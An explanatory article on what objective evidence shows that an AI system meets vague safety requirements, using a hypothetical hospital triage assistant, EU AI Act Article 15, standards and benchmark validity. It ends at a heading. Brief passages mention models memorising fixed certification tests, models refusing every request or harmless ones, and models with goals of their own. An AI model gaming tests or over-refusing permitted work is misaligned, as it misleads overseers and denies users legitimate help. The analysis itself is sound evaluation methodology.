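# What counts as objective evidence that an AI system meets an open-ended safety requirement

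## What objective evidence is and why open-ended requirements are hard to prove

In quality management, the discipline of checking that a product or service is what its maker promised, objective evidence means data that support a claim and that someone other than the claimant can check. The term has become important for artificial intelligence (AI) because laws, technical standards and company policies now require AI systems to be accurate and robust, to work under human oversight, or to behave as their developers intend. These texts seldom specify the conditions under which a system must do so, the metric to use, or the score that counts as a pass. A requirement that names a goal but leaves these details open is an open-ended requirement, and someone has to settle the details before anyone can prove that a system meets it.

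The usual definition of objective evidence comes from ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary whose fifth edition is *Quality management* (2026). ISO 19011, a set of guidelines for auditors, repeats the definition: objective evidence is "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which people can obtain through observation, measurement, test or other means (ISO, 2026). This definition includes even a supplier's private spreadsheet. The related definition of audit evidence adds the condition that outsiders can check the data, since it covers only information that is verifiable and relevant to the audit criteria. A company's announcement that its model did well in internal testing fails that condition until somebody outside can see the test cases, the outputs and the scoring rule. Choosing the cases and the rule still takes judgement, but the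 evidence is objective in that others can inspect those choices and repeat the scoring.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use objective evidence both to verify a system and to validate it. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines verification as confirming through objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *validation* (2024) defines validation as confirming that the system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, in real or simulated conditions of that use. Verification gives confidence that the engineers built the system correctly, and validation gives confidence that it was the right system to build.

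The science of measurement ties verification and validation more closely together. The *validation* entry from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring the concentration of nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. The procedure could meet every figure in its specification for water and still be unsuitable for serum. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of priorities for AI safety research, also separates verification from validation. One section covers specification and validation, which concern the system's purpose, and another covers verification, which concerns whether the system works as specified.

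Verification and validation both presuppose a specified requirement. Verification compares the system with that requirement, and validation also judges whether it was the right requirement for the intended use. The Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that it is meaningless to talk of verifying a system's safety when there is no standard the system could fail. A metal rod is rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures, so a test can show that it fails. The post argues that language models have no comparable standard. One reader objected that a rod in a car is exactly as safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. That is true, but without a standard, someone who has to say that the rod is safe has no test result to cite. The same reader added that a rod that meets its standard is safe only if the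 standard is reasonable, which is what validation has to judge.

### Why "robust" is not yet a specified requirement

A hypothetical hospital receives referral letters from family doctors. An assistant built on a language model reads each letter and marks it urgent or routine. A nurse then sees both the letter and the mark, and can change the mark before the referral joins a waiting list. If the assistant marks a routine case urgent, that patient takes an early appointment from someone who needs it more. If it marks an urgent case routine and the nurse does not notice, a seriously ill patient waits for weeks. The hospital's contract with the supplier requires the assistant to be accurate and robust, and to operate under meaningful human oversight.

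These requirements may already count as specified under the ISO vocabulary, which treats a requirement as specified once somebody has stated it, for instance in a document. But writing a word into a contract does not settle what would breach it. *Writing Requirements* (2022), a set of slides for a space-engineering course at Louisiana State University, lists "robust" among unverifiable terms, along with "flexible" and "user-friendly", and lists "as appropriate" among ambiguous ones. The EU AI Act uses both kinds of term when it requires an appropriate level of robustness. The slides' model sentences have a subject, a "shall" and a place for a quantity, for example that the structure shall withstand loads of a given size.

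The contract has no such quantities, and adding one would not be enough. If nine in ten referrals are routine, a program that marks every letter routine is 90% accurate but useless, because it misses every urgent one. To define "accurate", the hospital has to say which errors count and who decides whether a referral really was urgent. To define "robust", it has to say what the assistant must withstand, which might be bad spelling, a faxed page, letters from a new clinic, or a patient who has learned which phrases get an early appointment. "Meaningful oversight" by the nurse could require anything from the power to change a mark to a record of catching most of the wrong ones.

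Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, uses the term "under-specificity" for this gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification its builders work from. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) argues that the gap makes it harder for engineers and regulators to set concrete safety requirements that anyone could test against. Habli also warns that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may be a poor benchmark for new or unforeseen situations. That warning would apply to filling the gap with a measure of how well nurses sorted referrals before the assistant arrived.

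Company policies can have the same weakness. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework relied on tiers called AI Safety Levels. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* lists the open-ended description of those levels as one of six neglected problems, because such descriptions can make governance uncertain.

### Four claims from 10,000 clean tests

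Suppose the supplier now runs the assistant on 10,000 old referrals and reports no failures. That result might be cited in a sales brochure, an audit file or a submission to a regulator, each time in support of a different claim: that the testers saw no failure, that the assistant passed its test suite, that failures will be rare in use, or that failure is impossible.

"The testers saw no failure" is a statement about the past. To support it, the supplier needs an honest record of which version of the assistant ran, on which letters, with which results. The statement is true even if the testers overlooked failures.

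The claim "the assistant passed its test suite" also needs a rule. Before the run, someone must write down which letters belong to the suite, what counts as a failure, and what result is good enough (the acceptance criterion). The grader (the person, program or model that decides whether each answer is right) must then apply that rule correctly. If the supplier started with 12,000 letters and dropped the 2,000 on which the software crashed, the testers could truthfully report that they saw no wrong mark in the remaining 10,000, but the assistant would still not have passed.

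A passed test suite supports the prediction "failures will be rare in use" only if the test letters resemble the letters that will arrive, in their mix of illnesses, clinics and writing styles and in their share of urgent cases. If 9,000 of the 10,000 test letters were routine, the assistant had only 1,000 opportunities to make the dangerous mistake. The assistant and its surroundings also have to stay as they were on the day of the test, and an update to the underlying model may change the assistant without anyone noticing. "Rare" also needs a number, and a statistical argument, such as an upper confidence bound, has to connect the count of clean tests to that number. Often people require only that failures be rare. CMU's *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine-learning engineering, describes a delivery robot on the pavement, which people may accept as safe enough if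 its accidents are demonstrably rare and much less frequent than those that human operators cause.

No sample, however large, can prove that failure is impossible. An assistant that fails on one referral in 20,000 has about a 61% chance of handling 10,000 randomly chosen referrals without a failure. To rule out failure, the supplier would have to test every input the assistant might receive or prove that it handles them all correctly. CMU notes that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can in principle guarantee how software behaves, at substantial cost. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states, and "urgent", as a doctor uses it in a letter, has no formal definition that a proof could use.

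Even a claim well short of impossibility can require more than testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence, and that assessors also need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. That understanding is hard to get for deep learning, since even specialists struggle to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. Safety does not require harm to be impossible, either. Habli defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and adds that such freedom is rarely, if ever, a certainty. People state it with a degree of confidence, which a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, can set out. The useful claim for the hospital is therefore that failures are rare, which the supplier's 10,000 clean tests do not yet establish.

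### Evidence about process and evidence about outcomes

Besides test results, the supplier can offer documents such as a risk-management procedure, minutes of a review meeting, and certificates showing that every nurse completed a training course. These are evidence about process, meaning how people built, checked and introduced the assistant. Counts of wrongly marked referrals, or of patients who waited too long, are evidence about outcomes.

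Process evidence can be objective. A note to Electropedia's definition of verification lists document review among the ways to obtain the evidence. If the requirement is that every nurse complete the course, the certificates prove that the hospital has met it, but they don't prove that a trained nurse notices when the assistant is wrong. Using them to show that nurses notice such errors substitutes evidence of training for evidence of performance. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University sees this substitution as a general tendency, arguing in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that existing regimes, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act, emphasise organisational process over worst-case testing in individual experiments.

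The paperwork is still needed, because outcome figures depend on it. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, calls for test data that do not overlap with the model's training data. A model could score perfectly on 10,000 referrals whether or not it had seen those letters in training, and only a record of how the supplier handled the data can show which happened.

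### Evidence about a model and evidence about a system

The 10,000 tests may also have examined only the language model, when the requirement concerns the whole system. This would be true if the supplier fed clean, typed letters straight into the model and compared its answers with a key. The patient's safety also depends on the software that turns a scanned letter into text, the screen on which the nurse sees the mark, the nurse, and the number of letters the nurse has to review. If the system loses the second page of every fax, it can be unsafe even though the model makes no errors on typed text. A system with a mediocre model can still be safe if the nurse reliably catches its mistakes.

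Habli describes safety as a property of the whole system that depends on context, including whether doctors can detect bias in a diagnostic tool and whether a hospital relies on the technology to make up for a shortage of staff. Standards bodies have begun to include this view in their guidance. For example, the draft ISO/IEC technical specification DTS 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of AI components and their interactions with non-AI components.

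The distance between model and system is greatest for general-purpose models. Habli observes that their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, while the organisations that deploy them often lack the access to the model and its data needed to judge the likelihood of harm. So the hospital knows how it will use the model but has little of the developer's evidence about it. One commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* went further and wrote that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them, setting aside the possibility that a model has goals of its own. That is a large exception because claims about a model's alignment concern exactly this possibility. But the remark is close to right for a tool that sorts letters, and the hospital should want evidence from the system as the nurses will use it.

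### Why safety needs evidence of absence

A developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once. To support a safety claim, however, the supplier has to show that something will not happen, and one urgent referral left in the routine pile outweighs a thousand sorted correctly. Navaie calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" because developers must justify, with very high confidence, that no unacceptable failure will occur. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails on a benchmark are more informative than its score of 99.9%, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

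Absence can be proved when every case can be checked. A pharmacist can establish that a shelf holds no expired medicine by looking at every box. But suppose a hospital replaced its referral letters with a form of forty yes-or-no questions. The form could be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways, and 10,000 tests would cover roughly one in 110 million of them. Real letters are free text and vary far more. Navaie concludes that, because the inputs and outputs of capable AI systems are effectively unbounded, no programme of evaluation can "close the denominator of the failure probability". Nobody can list all the occasions on which the system might fail, so nobody can work out the share on which it does, and no finite set of tests delivers comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system.

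This argument is decisive against the claim that tests have shown failure to be impossible, but it is weaker than it looks against the claim that failures are rare. A tester can estimate how often a system fails if the sample of letters comes from the same source as future cases. The sample does not have to be a fixed share of all possible letters, just as a polling firm does not have to question a fixed share of the population. A hospital with a steady flow of referrals from the same forty practices can draw such a sample. The developer of a chatbot open to the public cannot do so with any confidence, because the uses keep changing and some users deliberately look for inputs that break it.

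The shortage of stable data also limits what AI safety work can borrow from older safety engineering. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie cites that figure only as an analogy, since alignment research has no comparable record of past failures, no well-defined list of ways to fail and no assurance that a system will behave tomorrow as it does today. The principle that carries over is that evidence should be more stringent where the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

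Tests that find no failures can still be evidence that there are none, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the tests were to find a failure if one existed. Navaie takes this idea of severe testing from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. The hospital would learn very little from testing the assistant on ten thousand letters that give the diagnosis in the first line. It might learn a good deal more from five hundred letters that experienced nurses had disagreed about, though not how often the assistant will err in routine use. Navaie compares this with medicine, where randomised trials cannot cover every kind of patient and leave some risk, but shared standards of evidence still make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to contest. Trials can do this because their protocols fix the treatment, the patients and the measure of success in advance. The hospital's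 contract uses the words "accurate", "robust" and "meaningful" but has not yet fixed any of the equivalents for the assistant.

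## Turning accuracy and robustness into testable claims

Before any test can show whether the referral assistant is accurate and robust, the hospital and its supplier have to make six decisions. They name the property, define it, fix the boundary of the system and its operating conditions, choose a metric, set the acceptance criterion, and agree on how the test data will determine whether the assistant meets that criterion. A patient could reasonably dispute any of these decisions, even though most of them look technical.

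### Naming and defining the property

Evaluators are unlikely to test a property that nobody has named. Whoever drafted the hospital's contract chose accuracy and robustness and left out, for instance, equal treatment of patients from different practices. The chosen terms then need definitions, and for these AI evaluators can borrow from social scientists, who have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology.

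*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from that work. The background concept covers everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which ties the word to something observable. Measurement instruments, such as labelling guidelines and scoring rules, turn observations into numbers. The measurements are the resulting numbers. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. The definition lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and people then count those patterns in a system's outputs. Disabled people reading the definition might object that it doesn't include calling them "inspirational".

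In the hospital's contract, "accurate" is still a background concept. A mark could count as right if it agrees with two consultants who read the same letter without seeing the mark, or if it fits what the patient turned out to have. If a family doctor forgets to mention a lump, a routine mark can be right by the first definition and wrong by the second. The supplier will prefer to be responsible only for what the letter contains, but the patient may not, and testing cannot settle which definition to use.

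Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to write the definition down separately from the instrument so that more people can argue about it. A patients' group can contest a written definition of "urgent" but not a scoring script. They observe that developers often go straight from a term to an instrument without defining the term. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who labelled the data had to use their own judgement, for example on whether a true generalisation counts. Nurses who label test letters without an agreed meaning of "urgent" would have to do the same. Even with a good definition, the instrument may measure something else, which is the problem of construct validity.

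### Boundary and operating conditions

The framework has no level for the population that a measurement describes, because social scientists often start from an existing dataset. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators of generative AI seldom do. The hospital has to decide whether the system begins with the faxed page or with clean text, and whether it ends with the assistant's mark or with the nurse's decision. If it ends with the nurse's decision, the test has to include nurses and becomes a test of the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. For accuracy and robustness, the system is defined here as beginning with the letter as it arrives and ending with the assistant's mark.

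The operating conditions might be letters about adults, in English, from the forty practices that refer to the hospital. Each exclusion makes the claim easier to meet but leaves the hospital without evidence for a group of patients. If the supplier excludes handwritten letters, somebody has to send those by another route. The hospital, rather than the supplier, should decide what to exclude, because it knows who its patients are and has to care for all of them.

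### Choosing a metric for accuracy

Suppose the supplier offers a cautious version and a selective version of the assistant, and the hospital runs both on the same 1,000 referrals. The consultants judge 100 of these urgent and 900 routine. The table also includes a program that marks every referral routine.

| | Cautious version | Selective version | Everything routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals marked urgent (of 100) | 95 | 60 | 0 |
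| Routine referrals marked urgent (of 900) | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Share of urgent referrals caught | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Share of urgent marks that are right | 51% | 86% | no urgent marks |

The selective version has much higher overall accuracy than the cautious one, which is barely more accurate than a program that does nothing. But the selective version leaves 40 urgent patients in the routine pile, while the cautious version leaves five.

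Choosing a metric means choosing how much weight each kind of error gets, whether or not the person choosing realizes it. Overall accuracy weights all errors equally. If the hospital considers a missed urgent referral *w* times as bad as a needless early appointment, the weighted error total is 40*w* + 10 for the selective version and 5*w* + 90 for the cautious version. The cautious version is better once *w* exceeds 80/35, or about 2.3, and most clinicians would probably set *w* far higher. A hospital with very few early appointments would still have to consider the 90 needless ones, because they displace other patients.

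Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 300 of the 1,000 referrals were urgent, and each version made errors at the same rates as before, the cautious version would score 91.5% overall and the selective one 87.2%. The ranking reverses although neither version has changed. An overall accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of urgent cases in the sample.

If the assistant may leave a letter to the nurse instead of marking it, the hospital also has to measure how often the assistant guesses on letters it cannot mark correctly.

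A score that counts only right answers doesn't show such guesses. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, while another answers 500 correctly and guesses wrong on 5% of the rest. The first gives 240 wrong answers and the second gives 25. The hospital would want the first model for a quiz, but it might well want the second for sorting patients. The guessing rate isn't enough on its own either, because a model that declined every question would get the best possible rate, zero.

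### The acceptance criterion and the decision rule

The hospital might require the assistant to catch at least 95% of urgent referrals and to mark no more than 10% of routine ones urgent. Statisticians cannot derive either figure. Accepting 95% means accepting that up to one urgent patient in twenty will depend on a nurse noticing the mistake. The hospital's clinical leaders should make that decision, and patients and regulators should be able to challenge it. The supplier has an interest in lenient limits, so it should not set them alone, and nobody should set them after seeing the results.

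The cautious version caught 95 of the 100 urgent letters. Whether it passed depends on the decision rule, which sets how to allow for chance in the sample. If only the observed share counts, 95 catches are enough. If the supplier has to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 95%, it needs 99 catches. If the hospital has to show with the same confidence that the true share is below 95% before it may reject the assistant, 91 catches are enough. All three rules use the same 95% criterion, but the risk of a misleading sample falls on the supplier if 99 catches are required and on the patients if 91 are accepted.

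With these decisions made, the accuracy requirement might read as follows. Version 3.1 of the assistant, given adult referral letters as they arrive from the forty practices, marks as urgent at least 95% of the urgent letters and no more than 10% of the routine ones. Two consultants who have not seen the assistant's marks decide which letters are urgent. The supplier shows both figures with 95% confidence, on letters the hospital draws at random after work on that version has ended. This wording is clumsier than "accurate", but a test can show it to be false, and the cautious version fails it.

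### Which changes must not change the answer

To test robustness, the hospital needs a list of changes to a letter that must not change the mark. The list might include spelling mistakes, a crooked scan, paragraphs in a different order, a drug's brand name in place of its generic name, and a different surname for the patient. Writing the list takes judgement about medicine and fairness. For example, a change to the patient's age may justify a different mark, because the same symptom can be urgent at seventy and routine at twenty. Somebody also has to limit the amount of change, since a doctor couldn't understand a letter with too many spelling mistakes either. Even certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change below a set size alters the answer, requires someone to define the change and its size.

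Testing with harmless changes alone is not enough, because a program that marks every letter routine would pass perfectly. The hospital also needs to test changes that must alter the mark, such as deleting the "no" from "no weight loss" in a letter where that symptom would make the case urgent.

The metric again affects the result. Suppose testers rewrite each of 100 urgent letters in ten ways, and the assistant makes 50 mistakes in the 1,000 runs, for an average accuracy of 95%. If all the mistakes fall on the same five letters, the assistant gets the other 95 right in every version. If they fall on fifty different letters, it gets only 50 right in every version. The average is the better guide to how many patients the assistant will miss, since each patient's doctor sends only one version of the letter. The number of letters it gets right in every version is the better measure of robustness,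 because it shows how many patients the assistant would handle correctly whichever of the ten wordings their doctor used.

### What Article 15 requires and what it leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies the contract's words to all systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires providers to design these systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and for consistent performance throughout their lifecycle. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law. It says the level should fit the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art", but neither passage gives a number.

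The Act requires providers to make some of the decisions themselves. They must declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9, on risk management, also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The supplier of the referral assistant therefore could not choose a pass mark after seeing the results, though it could still choose overall accuracy as its metric. The Commission is only required to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate".

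Robustness is even vaguer than accuracy, and Article 15 contains no duty to declare a metric for it. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Read literally, that phrase sets no passing threshold, because almost any system could be made a little more resilient with more effort or money. Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" for resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, but Article 15 deals with those under cybersecurity. If a patient has learned which phrases get an early appointment, using them might count as either a robustness or a cybersecurity problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience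 against disruptions to performance. That reading is sensible, but a provider still has to decide which disruptions to test and how large a drop in performance to allow.

Engineers who need to show compliance may fall back on good practice. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide that also finds the Act's terms unclear, links engineering techniques to parts of Article 15. One technique is containerisation, which packages software so that it runs in the same environment everywhere. Containerisation helps a system perform consistently, and an auditor can check for it, but a containerised assistant can still consistently miss 40 of every 100 urgent referrals.

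An official assessment can go ahead even when a requirement is general. A technical report on AI from the European standards bodies, available in part through iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled, and notes that these requirements "can be detailed or general". So an assessor may have to judge a system against a requirement that says only "appropriate".

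An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as safety components of machines. The amending law's second recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late preparation of standards among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

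### What the harmonised standards are meant to supply

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that providers who follow the standard meet the requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

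In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. The accuracy standard must require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, and to measure them reliably, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It should also supply suitable metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". The request defines accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, which should not be confused with "statistical accuracy", only one possible metric. That definition would make it hard to defend the selective version of the assistant by citing its 95% overall score. For robustness, the request only calls for specifications that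 cover everything in the relevant paragraph of Article 15.

The Commission wanted all this by 31 August 2025. The standards bodies missed the date, and in October they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the usual formal vote, and any comments are held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a certificate under it would be evidence about the provider's processes.

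The accuracy and robustness standards are further behind. In May 2025 the German standards institute DIN listed them as a single document, Part 2 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, with both projects starting on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as offering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A document that broad is unlikely to set the share of urgent referrals that an assistant must catch. In the meantime, providers can look to international work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a published ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks and a standard in preparation on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. But the Commission's request allows European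 standards to build on international ones only where these are compatible with the Act, so following an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

### Functional trustworthiness

Some auditors have proposed ways to assess AI systems without waiting for the standards. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised the draft AI Act for demanding extensive documentation without defining any testable level of quality. They proposed basing every assessment on a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent random samples from that domain. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certification, so the authors had a commercial interest in compulsory testing as well as a scientific argument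 for it.

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible referral letter, so their definition of the domain describes how someone would collect one random case at a time. The hospital could pick a random working day and then a random letter from that day's post. The description has to be clear enough that independent engineers who know the field would understand it in the same way. Testers may draw critical cases more often than they occur if they correct for it mathematically, which would help a hospital where only one letter in ten is urgent.

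In ordinary risk management, engineers estimate how likely a failure is. Nessler and colleagues set the pass mark by treating that likelihood as a target instead. The risk analysis determines how often the model may fail, and the test checks whether it meets that target. They call setting these minimum values a most delicate task because it involves ethics as well as safety. This method makes the hospital's choice of 95% visible, and someone must justify it, but it does not determine what the number should be.

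They also reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a certificate is worth money, information about a fixed set will leak into training, and the results will lose their meaning. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, a paper on the approval of AI safety components in machinery. If an approval test checks whether a sensor detects a black cylinder, a learning system can memorise the cylinder. They suggest that the certifying authority create representative test data that the manufacturer has never seen.

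Functional trustworthiness suits the referral assistant because the hospital can sample its letters. Nessler and colleagues concede that it works less well elsewhere. For a chatbot, they would certify only the responses to typical first prompts, and random samples do not measure the risk from people who deliberately search for inputs that cause failure. Each model update also requires a new test. Nessler and colleagues note that "robustness" sometimes refers to behaviour outside the defined domain, where valid measures are often difficult and sometimes impossible to design. The hospital can avoid part of that difficulty by including bad faxes in the domain, so that mistakes on them count against accuracy.

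TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners have since carried out several audits of systems in use. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reports common faults, including test data that had leaked into development, poorly defined domains and a lack of checks for changes in the incoming data. These are the auditors' own accounts and do not show whether certified systems fail less often. They do suggest that providers have trouble defining the domain and sampling test data, well before the pass mark becomes an issue.

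### Fixed thresholds or goals

A legislator could avoid much of this by writing numerical thresholds into the rules. A hospital could then compare suppliers on the same scale, a regulator could prove a breach, and a supplier could not choose a threshold its product already meets. Fixed thresholds would also spare small firms some expense. Locherer and colleagues favour an assurance argument, their term for a safety case, but admit that smaller companies may struggle with the cost and labour of the tools and processes behind it.

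However, a threshold that suits referral letters is irrelevant to a sensor that stops a machine when a hand comes near. In its standardisation request, the Commission accepts that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose, and asks for a range of technical options for manufacturers to choose from. A fixed threshold can also become too lenient as the state of the art improves, and it means little unless the rule also fixes the sample, as the reversal between the two versions of the assistant showed. Locherer and colleagues add that checking a long list of requirements is not enough for AI, because nobody can trace each requirement to a particular part of a learned model.

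Locherer and colleagues also want "precise claims" that turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model, and Article 9 already requires thresholds to be set before testing, so the two camps disagree mainly about who sets them. A single figure for all high-risk systems would be arbitrary. But for a narrow use in which everyone agrees on the worst error, the sector's regulator could reasonably set a minimum and leave the remaining choices to the provider. A rule that assistants of this kind must catch 95% of urgent referrals would exclude the selective version. Under Article 15 alone, its supplier could truthfully state "95% accuracy" in the instructions for use.

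## Whether a benchmark measures the property it names

The supplier of the referral assistant could avoid much of this work by citing a benchmark, a published set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Suppose its brochure says the underlying language model scored 97% on a benchmark called "medical safety". Outsiders can check the figure by rerunning a public benchmark, so the score is objective evidence, but whether it is evidence of medical safety depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure.

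### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark's makers write, collect or generate the prompts. Many prompts in a safety benchmark are requests for something harmful, such as help with fraud, and some are innocent requests that sound harmful. Evaluators send each prompt to the model and record the response. A grader, usually a second language model with a written scoring guide, decides whether the response passed. The score is the average of these decisions. Some evaluators also average the scores from several benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks, covering six kinds of risk such as violence and deception, and applied them to 24 models.

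If the model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, the score also depends on the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. As Anthropic notes, an agent evaluation tests the harness and the model together.

A reader who sees the 97% will probably infer that the model tends to behave safely. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) divides such an inference into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the recorded passes and failures, the claim is that a model with a higher score is safer in some respect, and the warrant is the reason to think the data support the claim. Calculating the score does not provide the warrant. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone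 built. A LessWrong post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists, who have to test for traits such as personality, developed several ways to check a warrant.

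A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the property. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests breaking the overall concern down into the outcomes that would realise it, and those outcomes into factors that evaluators can measure. A benchmark for self-harm risk that contained only blunt one-line requests would lack content validity, because in real conversations the risk can build over many messages.

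Convergent validity means a benchmark's results agree with other tests of the same property. If two benchmarks both test whether models protect private information, they should rank roughly the same models highest. Discriminant validity means the results do not simply follow those of tests for something else. A model that refuses every request would rank first for refusing harmful requests, but also for unhelpfulness. Evaluators also need harmless prompts to distinguish refusing harmful requests from being unhelpful in general.

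A test has predictive validity if its results predict what happens outside the test. For the hospital, this would mean that models with higher "medical safety" scores miss fewer urgent referrals. The hospital could check this by running several models on old referrals and comparing their ranking by urgent referrals missed with their ranking by benchmark score. A benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions might well fail this check, because picking a diagnosis from four options is easier than noticing it in a rambling letter.

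A benchmark can have one kind of validity without the others. For example, two benchmarks may agree perfectly because their makers copied the same prompts, even if neither predicts anything.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers check any of this. The review started from 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Keywords and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

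Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or sampling error.

Many benchmark makers also used convenience samples, meaning whatever data were easy to get. These were the only source in 12.3% of cases and one of several sources in another 27.0%. (The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

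Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar properties, which is relevant to convergent validity, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is relevant to predictive validity.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies release without publishing at a conference, including many of the tests behind companies' safety claims. The review is therefore better evidence about benchmarking practices in general than about safety benchmarks.

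Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any dataset they reuse, prepare for the test leaking into training data, compare models with statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Measuring only the phenomenon is difficult. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model can lose marks for formatting even when its answer is right.

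They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They are more cautious about using its scores to measure logical reasoning. A benchmark can therefore be valid for supporting one claim but not another.

### Whether "harmful refusal" is one property

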